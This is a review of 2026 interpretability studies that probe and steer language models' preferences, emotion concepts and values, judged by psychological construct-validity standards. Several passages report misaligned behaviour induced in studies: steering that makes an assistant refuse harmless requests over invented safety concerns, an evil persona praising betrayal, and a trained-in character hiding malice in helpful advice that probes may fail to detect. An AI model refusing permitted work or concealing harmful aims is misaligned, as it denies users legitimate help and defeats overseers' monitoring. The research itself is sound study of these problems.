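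Other evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, models' persistence depends on who receives the money, so some values seem to affect effort. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when asked direct questions than when playing strategic games. Researchers who want to use utilities to predict another behaviour should test that behaviour directly.

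### A probe for the model's own choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to complete. The choice therefore had a consequence, unlike a choice between hypothetical outcomes such as getting a kayak and reducing poverty. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They computed a utility for each task using Mazeika and colleagues' method.

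They then showed the model one task at a time, recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, and fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility. They call the probe's direction the preference vector. (Some other studies use "preference" differently. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish answers that a dataset marks as preferred from those it marks as rejected. Such probes concern the dataset's ratings, not the model's own choices.)

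On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, so it had not just memorised its training tasks. It might still have learned only which topics the model likes or dislikes, such as fiction or tax questions. To test this, the researchers divided the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87, so the probe had learned more than a list of liked and disliked topics.

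The probe might also recognise more general features of a task, such as being short or friendly. To test this, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. The encoder plays no part in Gemma's choices, so its predictions can rely only on the text. It did worse than the probes for both Gemma and Qwen, and the gap was wider on unseen topics. This is good evidence that the probes use more than the encoder captures. But Gemma and Qwen may understand the tasks better than the encoder does, so the extra accuracy could come from better descriptions of the tasks rather than from the models' evaluations of them.

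A stronger test keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers, because the scores of a probe that read only the task would not change. When the researchers added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed in line with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In a subtler version, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character Gemma was asked to play, so that the character either loved or hated something. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the score for the task related to it changed the most out of 50 tasks.

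### The evil persona

In one test, the researchers told Gemma to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive work. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and followed every request with an answer that did what the user asked. They then took the probe's score at the end of each answer and subtracted the score for the harmless request from the score for the harmful one.

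| Average difference, harmful minus harmless | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe on Gemma's activations scored harmless tasks higher when Gemma was the default assistant and harmful tasks higher when it played Kross. A probe that simply detected harm should have scored the same kind of task higher in both cases. The encoder received the same conversations, including the description of Kross, and the difference between its scores for harmful and harmless tasks kept the same sign. This suggests that the probe responded to more than the wording of the conversation. A control persona called Aura, which claims to have inner experiences, reduced the difference in the probe's scores but did not reverse it, so a persona prompt alone does not cause the reversal.

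The sign flipped clearly only for Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe after the answer. When they read it after the user's request, or used Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero but kept its sign. The encoder's difference also shrank by about two thirds. In a related test with true and false statements, an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's sign as well, so text alone can sometimes produce a flip.

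### Changing the choice by steering

A direction can predict choices without influencing them, so Gilg and colleagues tested whether changing the preference vector would change Gemma's choices. They added the vector to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. Gemma's probability of choosing a task rose from about 1 percent with strong steering against it to 99 percent with strong steering towards it. Steering worked even when only one of the tasks was harmful. A random direction of the same size had no effect, so the result was not due to general disruption. The researchers chose the strongest setting after seeing the results, but such a large effect cannot depend much on that choice.

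In a small pilot on Qwen, steering moved choices by only about 6 percentage points, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Qwen processes each word with only some of its components, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that this may weaken steering. The result shows again that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction controls behaviour.

Even in Gemma, removing the direction from the activations left 98 to 99 percent of choices unchanged. Surprisingly, removing random directions changed more choices. The model's choice probably depends on many directions, so pushing hard along this one can determine the outcome, but the model can also choose without it. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim to have found *a* preference direction, not the only one. Other directions predicted utilities about as well on familiar topics but did not generalise to new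 ones.

### Whose preferences does it read?

The researchers also tested the probe on Gemma while it played six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and Kross. They had trained the probe only on the default assistant, whose utilities correlated with Kross's at −0.15. The probe's predictions still correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.24, whereas a probe that predicted only the assistant's preferences should have scored about −0.15. For every pair of characters, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the similarity between their preferences would suggest.

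These characters therefore seem to share part of what the probe detects. But a correlation of 0.24 is weak, and the probes remained biased towards the character they were trained on. Across pairs of the six other characters, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the character it was trained on and at only 0.43 with those of the character it was applied to. A researcher who applied such a probe to an unfamiliar character would mostly be measuring the preferences of the original one.

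Probes transferred less reliably to characters that had been trained into the model. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B transferred to all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into it, including one that hides malice in helpful advice. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. This is a concern for detecting harmful preferences that a model acquires in training, because the probe could fail when the preferences have changed the most.

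### Preference, favourability or compliance

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. On Gemma, the average scores of the two groups were 1.9 standard deviations apart. This could mean that the assistant prefers telling the truth, or that the probe's direction represents something broader, such as whether anything in the conversation is good or bad, fitting or unfitting. When the researchers told Gemma to be a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher than true ones.

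A probe that tracks general favourability is compatible with what Gilg and colleagues claim. They call a representation evaluative if it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and they present the result on truth as evidence that the vector generalises. But when researchers use the probe to measure preferences between tasks, a high score could mean that the model prefers the task, or that the request contains a true and pleasant statement.

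A more serious alternative is that the vector tracks compliance with the persona prompt. The prompt for Kross explicitly describes him as loving harm, and the prompt about cheese specifies what the character adores. In open conversation, steering also made the evil persona more evil. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play Kross, while the steered model stayed in character and praised betrayal and misfortune. One would expect this result if steering simply made the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

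Gilg and colleagues reply with several pieces of evidence:

- Steering can make Kross choose a harmless task, which goes against his persona prompt. The choice follows whichever task the researchers steer towards.
- Steering still works, slightly less strongly, when the persona prompt is in an earlier message.
- The probe transfers to the Llama characters, which have no persona prompt to comply with.
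- When a prompt says that the character loves maths but hates cheese, and the task is a maths problem about cheese, the probe follows the model's actual choice, which the prompt does not settle.
- The researchers trained the probe without any persona prompt.
- Steering strongly affects the default assistant, and not by making it more obedient. Pushed one way, it refuses harmless requests by inventing safety concerns. Pushed the other way, it turns down work as beneath it.

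The first reply is the strongest, because if the vector only increased obedience to the prompt, steering towards a harmless task should have made Kross choose the harmful one. Together, the replies make it unlikely that simple compliance with a persona prompt explains the results. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the replies do not rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how much a task stands out.

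The direction could still represent what the current character is *supposed* to do rather than what it prefers. The assistant is supposed to help and tell the truth, and Kross is supposed to cause harm. Adding the direction to a task would then mark that task as the one to do. To test this, researchers could find harmless tasks that the assistant avoids when it has a choice, then order it to do them. The tasks should now score high if the direction represents what the assistant is supposed to do, and still score low if it represents preference.

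### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) started with words for emotions and then asked whether the corresponding directions affected choices. This reversed the order used by Gilg and colleagues, who started with choices and then asked what their direction meant.

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion, leaving out the first 49 word pieces of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce the influence of topic and style, they also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

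Claude had written the stories, so the vectors might have captured its storytelling habits. The researchers ran them on a large collection of other documents, where each vector was most active on passages that expressed its emotion. The vectors also responded to descriptions of situations that did not name the emotion. For example, the "guilty" vector was active when a user had forgotten their mother's birthday.

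In another check, the researchers varied only the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The "afraid" vector could not have relied on frightening words, because the wording stayed the same. These checks have partly known answers, since nearly everyone agrees that an overdose is frightening.

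Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active its emotion vectors were on the words describing the activity. Activity of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activity of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

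These correlations alone are not very surprising, because the list included both kind acts and crimes. Anything that distinguishes pleasant descriptions from unpleasant ones would correlate with the scores. A comparison with a text encoder, like the one Gilg and colleagues made, would show how much of the correlations the descriptions alone can explain. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple text encoder might arrange the emotions in much the same way.

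Steering gives better evidence. The researchers added an emotion vector to the words of half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with an unsteered rival would now win about 77 percent of them with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that correlated more strongly with preference also changed the scores more when added (*r* = 0.85). This agreement did not result from how the vectors were made, because none had been fitted to Claude's choices.

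Both studies may have found a direction for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Valence was the main difference among the emotion vectors, and it matched human ratings with a correlation of 0.81. If Gilg and colleagues' preference vector also tracks valence, that would explain why it responds to truth as well. Researchers could check this by building emotion vectors for Gemma and testing whether the preference vector predicts any choices that the emotion vectors don't.

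### What the researchers decline to conclude

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or next few words, so an active "blissful" vector does not mean that Claude is blissful. When Claude writes about a frightened character, for example, the vectors represent that character's fear. The researchers also trained a different probe to detect a lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which speakers hid their feelings or talked about something else. The probe did well on similar dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data.

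They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that these representations help to cause. They say these emotions may work quite differently from human ones and do not imply subjective experience. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), likewise says that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything".

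Gilg and colleagues are similarly careful not to claim that Gemma or Qwen has experiences that feel good or bad. Their work is partly motivated by the welfare of AI systems, because some theories of consciousness hold that a being needs evaluative representations to have such experiences. But on those theories, the representations are not sufficient.

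## Validity tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists also measure traits that can't be checked against known answers, such as anxiety and honesty. In the 1950s they worked out how to justify such measures, and interpretability researchers have begun to apply the same reasoning to probes and steering directions.

### Evidence without a criterion

An employer can check a hiring test against how well people later do the job. Psychologists call such an outcome a criterion. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called an attribute a construct when no available criterion for it is fully adequate. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

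Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The strong correlations fit anxiety and the weak ones count against ambition, though no single result is conclusive.

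A researcher could collect the same kinds of evidence for a probe that supposedly measures moral wrongness:

- Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Acts with high probe scores should also be the acts that the model most often advises users against.
- Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not follow some other construct. The probe's score should stay the same if a story becomes more upsetting but the act is no more wrong.
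- A network of predicted relations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, connects the construct to other constructs and to observations. For example, the score for breaking a promise should fall if the other person had already released the speaker from it.

A failed prediction doesn't show what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if two tests of the same construct disagree, either test could be wrong, or the researchers may have misunderstood the construct.

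They were nevertheless optimistic that a measure can become better than the judgments used to create it. People first judged temperature by touch, and mercury thermometers roughly agreed with those judgments. Observers also agreed closely on thermometer readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. People then trusted the thermometer over their hands. In principle, people could come to trust a probe over the fallible moral labels it was trained on, but its scores would need to show regularities more clearly than the labels do, as thermometer readings did with melting points. The moral probes built so far have shown no such regularities.

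Psychologists often fall short of this standard themselves. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Separating the trait from the method

Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* notes that the idea of a network came without a practical procedure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) tried to supply one. It argued that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so researchers should measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations.

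Two different measures of honesty should correlate with each other more strongly than honesty correlates with another trait, even when the same method measures both traits. The traits should also correlate in the same pattern whichever method researchers use.

Campbell and Fiske give an example in which two measures of honesty barely agreed. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's honesty and courtesy, and a word-association test measured the same traits. Rated honesty correlated at 0.74 with rated courtesy but at only 0.12 with honesty on the word test. The children may have given high ratings to classmates they liked. The word test's low reliability (0.38, compared with 0.80 for the honesty ratings) doesn't fully explain the 0.12, because two measures with those reliabilities could still correlate at up to about 0.55, the square root of the product of the reliabilities.

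Reblitz-Richardson extracted directions for moral foundations from two datasets. If we treat each dataset as a method, these directions have the same problem. On average, directions for *different* foundations from one dataset were more similar than directions for the *same* foundation from different datasets.

### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, looked for discriminant evidence in a large set of probes. The study starts from a toy case. Let *T* be the target concept and *N* a nuisance attribute, each either 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

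*s*₁ = *T*

*s*₂ = *T* + α*N*, where 0 < α < 1

Suppose *T* is wrongness, *N* is whether somebody gets hurt, and α is 0.5.

| Act | *T* | *N* | *s*₁ | *s*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating up a stranger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Breaking a promise that the other person has forgotten | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pulling out a patient's infected tooth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reading a novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores put every wrong act above every permissible one, so both have an AUC of 1. But if the dentist uses an anaesthetic and the patient feels no pain, *s*₂ falls from 0.5 to 0 and *s*₁ does not change. An accuracy test cannot distinguish a measure of wrongness from a measure of wrongness mixed with harm. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change *N* while keeping *T* fixed.

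Klein did this with real texts, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, probes had to distinguish surgeons from nurses in short biographies, and the nuisance was the person's gender. A language model edited each biography, swapping only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. In restaurant reviews, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In Amazon reviews, the target was negative sentiment and the nuisance was either negation ("not", "never") or first-person wording.

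For each setting and model, Klein built 70 standard linear probes that differed in layer, fitting method and settings. In the main condition, the target and the nuisance matched in 90 percent of the training texts. That rate is realistic for the biographies, where 85 percent of surgeons were men and 91 percent of nurses were women.

Two language models checked the edits, and Klein kept an edit only if both agreed that it had left the target unchanged. As a control, Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. The measure of sensitivity is

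average change in score after a nuisance edit / difference between the two classes' average scores

A result of 1 means the nuisance edit moves the score as far as a change of class would. In the toy case, *s*₂ has a sensitivity of 0.5 if all four kinds of act are equally common.

The table shows the range among probes that were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one.

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
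|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | First-person wording | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

The best probe for the biographies had an AUC of 0.998 on Qwen, and 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to it. Yet changing only the person's gender moved the scores of some of these probes by 9 percent of the gap between surgeons and nurses, and the scores of others by 42 percent. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 1 to 6 percent.

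Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes were sensitive. On Gemma, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was −0.61 for restaurant reviews, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive, but +0.38 for biographies. Convergent evidence did not reliably predict sensitivity either. When edits changed the opinion of the service, all of the most accurate probes responded about as strongly as they should (0.84 to 1.19), but their response to edits about food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89, depending on the probe, the model and the training data.

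The results for first-person wording suggest that the sensitivity comes from how the training texts are selected. In ordinary Amazon reviews, such wording is almost equally common whether the review is positive or negative. But when Klein selected training texts in which it correlated with negative sentiment, probes relied on it more than on negation, which is more common in ordinary negative reviews. A researcher who collects moral examples carelessly could likewise make a probe rely on a detail unrelated to morality.

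### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy is to balance the training texts so that the target and the nuisance are unrelated. With balanced texts, the average shift for the most accurate probes stayed within 8 percent of the class gap in the biographies and both Amazon settings. Balancing worked less well for the restaurant reviews, where individual scores still moved by a median of 25 percent. In these models, the directions for liking the service and liking the food were very similar, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. The directions for wrongness and harm may well be similar too, in which case balancing might not be enough.

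Klein's second remedy keeps the unbalanced training data but chooses among the finished probes differently. It picks the probe that does best on conflicting cases, such as female surgeons and male nurses. The third adds probes with the nuisance partly erased. To build these, Klein calculated how the average activation differs between men and women within each occupation, and removed those directions before fitting the probe. The sensitivity of the chosen probe on Qwen changed as follows:

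| Nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best standard probe on conflicting cases | Best probe on conflicting cases, erased ones included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| First-person wording | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Using conflicting cases to choose among standard probes lowered the average AUC only slightly, by at most 0.012. When the erased probes were also candidates, the drop was at most 0.007. Another rule picked the probe whose scores were least informative about the nuisance within each class. It was less reliable and made the sensitivity to negation slightly worse.

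All of these remedies require someone to name the nuisance variable and label it in the data. A probe that passes the test for gender could still be sensitive to age. Klein therefore treats passing as necessary evidence for a claim about what a probe measures, but not as proof of construct validity. The study also covers only linear probes on two fairly small models. It examines what a probe's score tracks in the text, not what the model uses to choose its answers.

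### Why moral edits are harder

None of the four main settings involves a moral concept. The closest is a supplementary test with online comments, where the target was toxicity and the nuisance was whether the comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. With unbalanced training data, the most accurate probes did worse than chance on conflicting cases, tending to rate harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. The remedies helped here too, but they lowered the AUC more than in the main settings. On Qwen, sensitivity to the nuisance fell from 0.43 to 0.15 and the AUC fell by 0.034.

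Klein left this test out of the main results because most of the edits failed the check. Each edit replaced the group in a comment with another, such as Christians or straight people, and both judges accepted only 13 percent of the edits in one direction and 29 percent in the other. Such an edit can change what a comment alleges, as when "straight" replaces "gay" in a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple.

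This problem would be worse for wrongness because, as with the details of the trolley problems, whether harm counts as a nuisance attribute depends on one's moral views. If an edit makes a broken promise harmless, someone who judges acts by their consequences will say the edit changed the wrongness too. People are therefore least likely to agree on how to test whether a wrongness probe separates wrongness from harm, which is the separation that matters most to its users.

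People who disagree about whether it was wrong to break a promise can still agree that changing the promise-breaker's name from Tom to Ahmed makes no moral difference. Discriminant tests of this kind require agreement only about whether two cases are morally alike, so researchers can run them on contested cases that have no agreed label. The probes trained on the ETHICS benchmark failed such a test when their scores changed with paraphrasing. Passing would not show that a probe measures wrongness, but it would rule out some other things the probe might be measuring, without researchers having to settle any moral question.

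### A theory in place of labels

Some researchers take their predictions from Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges the basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence is close to universalism, for example, while self-direction is opposite conformity. If a model's directions for these values capture what the values mean, the similarities between the directions might follow the same pattern.

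Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this with a version of the theory that has 20 values, placed 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity between the values in positions *b* and *b*′ is

*T*(*b*, *b*′) = cos(18° × min(|*b* − *b*′|, 20 − |*b* − *b*′|))

Taking the minimum gives the shorter distance around the circle. The predicted similarity is cos 18° ≈ 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposite values.

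The researchers extracted a direction for each value from questions with two answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. Most of the questions came from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled by the values expressed, and a language model wrote the neutral answers. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, and used rank correlation to compare the 190 results with the predictions.

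They did this for seven steering methods. Four start from the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. The other three (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) derive a direction from a training objective that rewards the value-expressing answer. The table gives each method's correlation with the circle and its steering gain, the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the value-expressing answer.

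| Method | Fit to circle, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain | Fit to circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
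| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | | 0.24 | |

On Qwen, OPT steered about as well as sparse activation steering, but its directions had almost no relation to the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that such methods find shortcuts, because any direction that produces the desired answer satisfies the objective, whether or not the model uses it to represent the value. This is plausible, and a good reason not to infer a direction's meaning from successful steering. However, this pattern of similar steering with different structure appeared only on Qwen. On Llama, the three methods that fitted the circle best also steered much better than the rest.

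The researchers also steered towards one value and measured the effect on the other 19. After they corrected for how strong each direction was and how easily each value could be raised, steering with the activation-based methods tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. The other three methods showed little of this pattern. The steering experiment is better evidence than the similarities alone because it tests predictions about behaviour.

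### What a match with the circle is worth

Abootorabi and colleagues describe the circle as a robust ground truth, but they acknowledge that psychologists recover it only approximately from people's questionnaire answers, so even a perfect set of directions would not have to match it exactly. The questionnaires record which values the same people tend to consider important, not which values are similar in meaning. A direction built from texts about a value could reflect either relationship.

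The researchers repeated the comparison with moral foundations theory, which divides morality differently. It makes no prediction about angles and only sorts its six foundations into two families. The activation-based directions were slightly more similar within families than between them, by 0.04 to 0.10. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the theory predicts so little that many other arrangements would also have passed the test.

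The reported significance of the match (*p* < 10⁻¹³) is also overstated. The calculation treats the 190 similarities as independent observations, although they come from only 20 directions. If the direction for tradition is wrong, all 19 similarities that involve it are wrong too. A better test would shuffle the names of the 20 values many times and count how often the shuffled names fit the circle as well as the real ones. A correlation of 0.5 would probably still be significant under this test, but the weaker results might not be.

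Part of the structure could also come from the labels. Crowdworkers often assigned several values to the same argument. If compatible values such as security and conformity share many arguments, their directions will be similar partly because the researchers built them from the same texts. When Abootorabi and colleagues prioritized arguments with a single label, the correlation for sparse activation steering on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31. About half of the examples still had several labels, so using only single-label arguments might reduce the correlation further.

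The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and the researchers take this as a sign that the new sample was different. But that baseline uses the same labelled texts, so shared labels would have inflated it too. Their main finding holds up better, since the activation-based methods still fitted the circle more closely than the others on both models. The difference also remained when they paraphrased every question and answer, so the exact wording is unlikely to explain it.

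Finally, language models learn from text in which people discuss these values, including psychologists' writings about the circle. A text encoder, like the one Gilg and colleagues used as a baseline for preferences, might reproduce much of the same circle. If it did, the circle would show little about the model beyond the text it has read. The model could still represent how the values are related, since it has to learn this from somewhere.

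### Values with and without an instruction

The direction found for a value also depends on how researchers get the model to express it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers gave models about 26,000 real user questions, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a value such as stimulation. Another model judged which answers expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the average activation on answers that did not express the value from the average on answers that did. They call the result an intrinsic value vector when there was no special instruction and a prompted value vector when there was one.

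Both kinds of vector worked for steering. On a values questionnaire with a six-point scale, adding the intrinsic vectors to Qwen2.5-7B raised scores for the targeted values by an average of 1.86 points, and adding the prompted vectors raised them by 2.44. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector the part that lay along the other. What remained of the intrinsic vectors raised scores by only 0.23 points, while what remained of the prompted vectors raised them by 1.31.

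Much of what the prompted vectors add is shared across values. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Adding their common direction made models somewhat better at following an instruction about grammatical gender in a translation, but not at following simple formatting rules. The researchers interpret this direction as a tendency to comply with instructions. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it is an effect of the method that appears in the measurement of every trait. A researcher who had only the prompted vectors might have mistaken this tendency for part of the model's concept of tradition or power.

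Calling the vector "intrinsic" overstates what the procedure can show. Without an instruction, a model is more likely to express tradition when the user asks about wedding customs than about a spreadsheet. The intrinsic vector for tradition could therefore partly represent the topics in which tradition comes up. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the influence of any single topic, but not of topics that regularly accompany the value.

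Han and colleagues also compared the part that the two vectors share with Schwartz's circle. They rotated and rescaled the directions to match the circle as closely as possible, then measured the fit with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.71, but random directions reached 0.56 because the procedure can make almost any four points fit fairly well. For the ten separate values, Qwen's fit was 0.29, against 0.23 for random directions. In the other two models, real and random directions scored the same to two decimal places, 0.24 in one model and 0.25 in the other. The real directions clearly beat a version with shuffled value names, which scored about 0.17 in each model, but these results add little evidence that models organise individual values in a circle.

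### Shared structure and different priorities

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 language models rank the same 140 moral statements by priority. They found three typical viewpoints among the people, including one centred on empathy and protection, and used these to map how the statements relate to each other. The rank correlation between this map and the models' maps never exceeded 0.18. One might expect a closer match in behaviour from a model whose internal directions resemble human values.

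That figure probably understates the resemblance, because the human map reflects differences between people, while each model's map reflects how its ranking varied across repeats of the same task, which may be mostly noise. A simpler comparison of each model's average ranking with the closest human viewpoint gave a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. These correlations are still weak, but the 35 people are a small sample, and the researchers do not present them as a standard of correct morality.

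The study also shows why consistent answers don't establish validity. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking every time, with an average correlation of 0.997 between runs, but its map was unrelated to the human one. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its average rankings before and after was only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at another. Campbell and Fiske would call agreement between repeated runs "reliability", because the method stays the same. They reserved "validity" for agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

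Even a perfect match between a model's directions and Schwartz's circle would not show what the model values. In Schwartz's theory, people share this structure but differ in their priorities. Someone who puts power first and someone who puts benevolence first both experience the two as conflicting, and a novelist can describe that conflict accurately without siding with either. A model that matched the circle could likewise favour power, favour benevolence, or have no priorities of its own.
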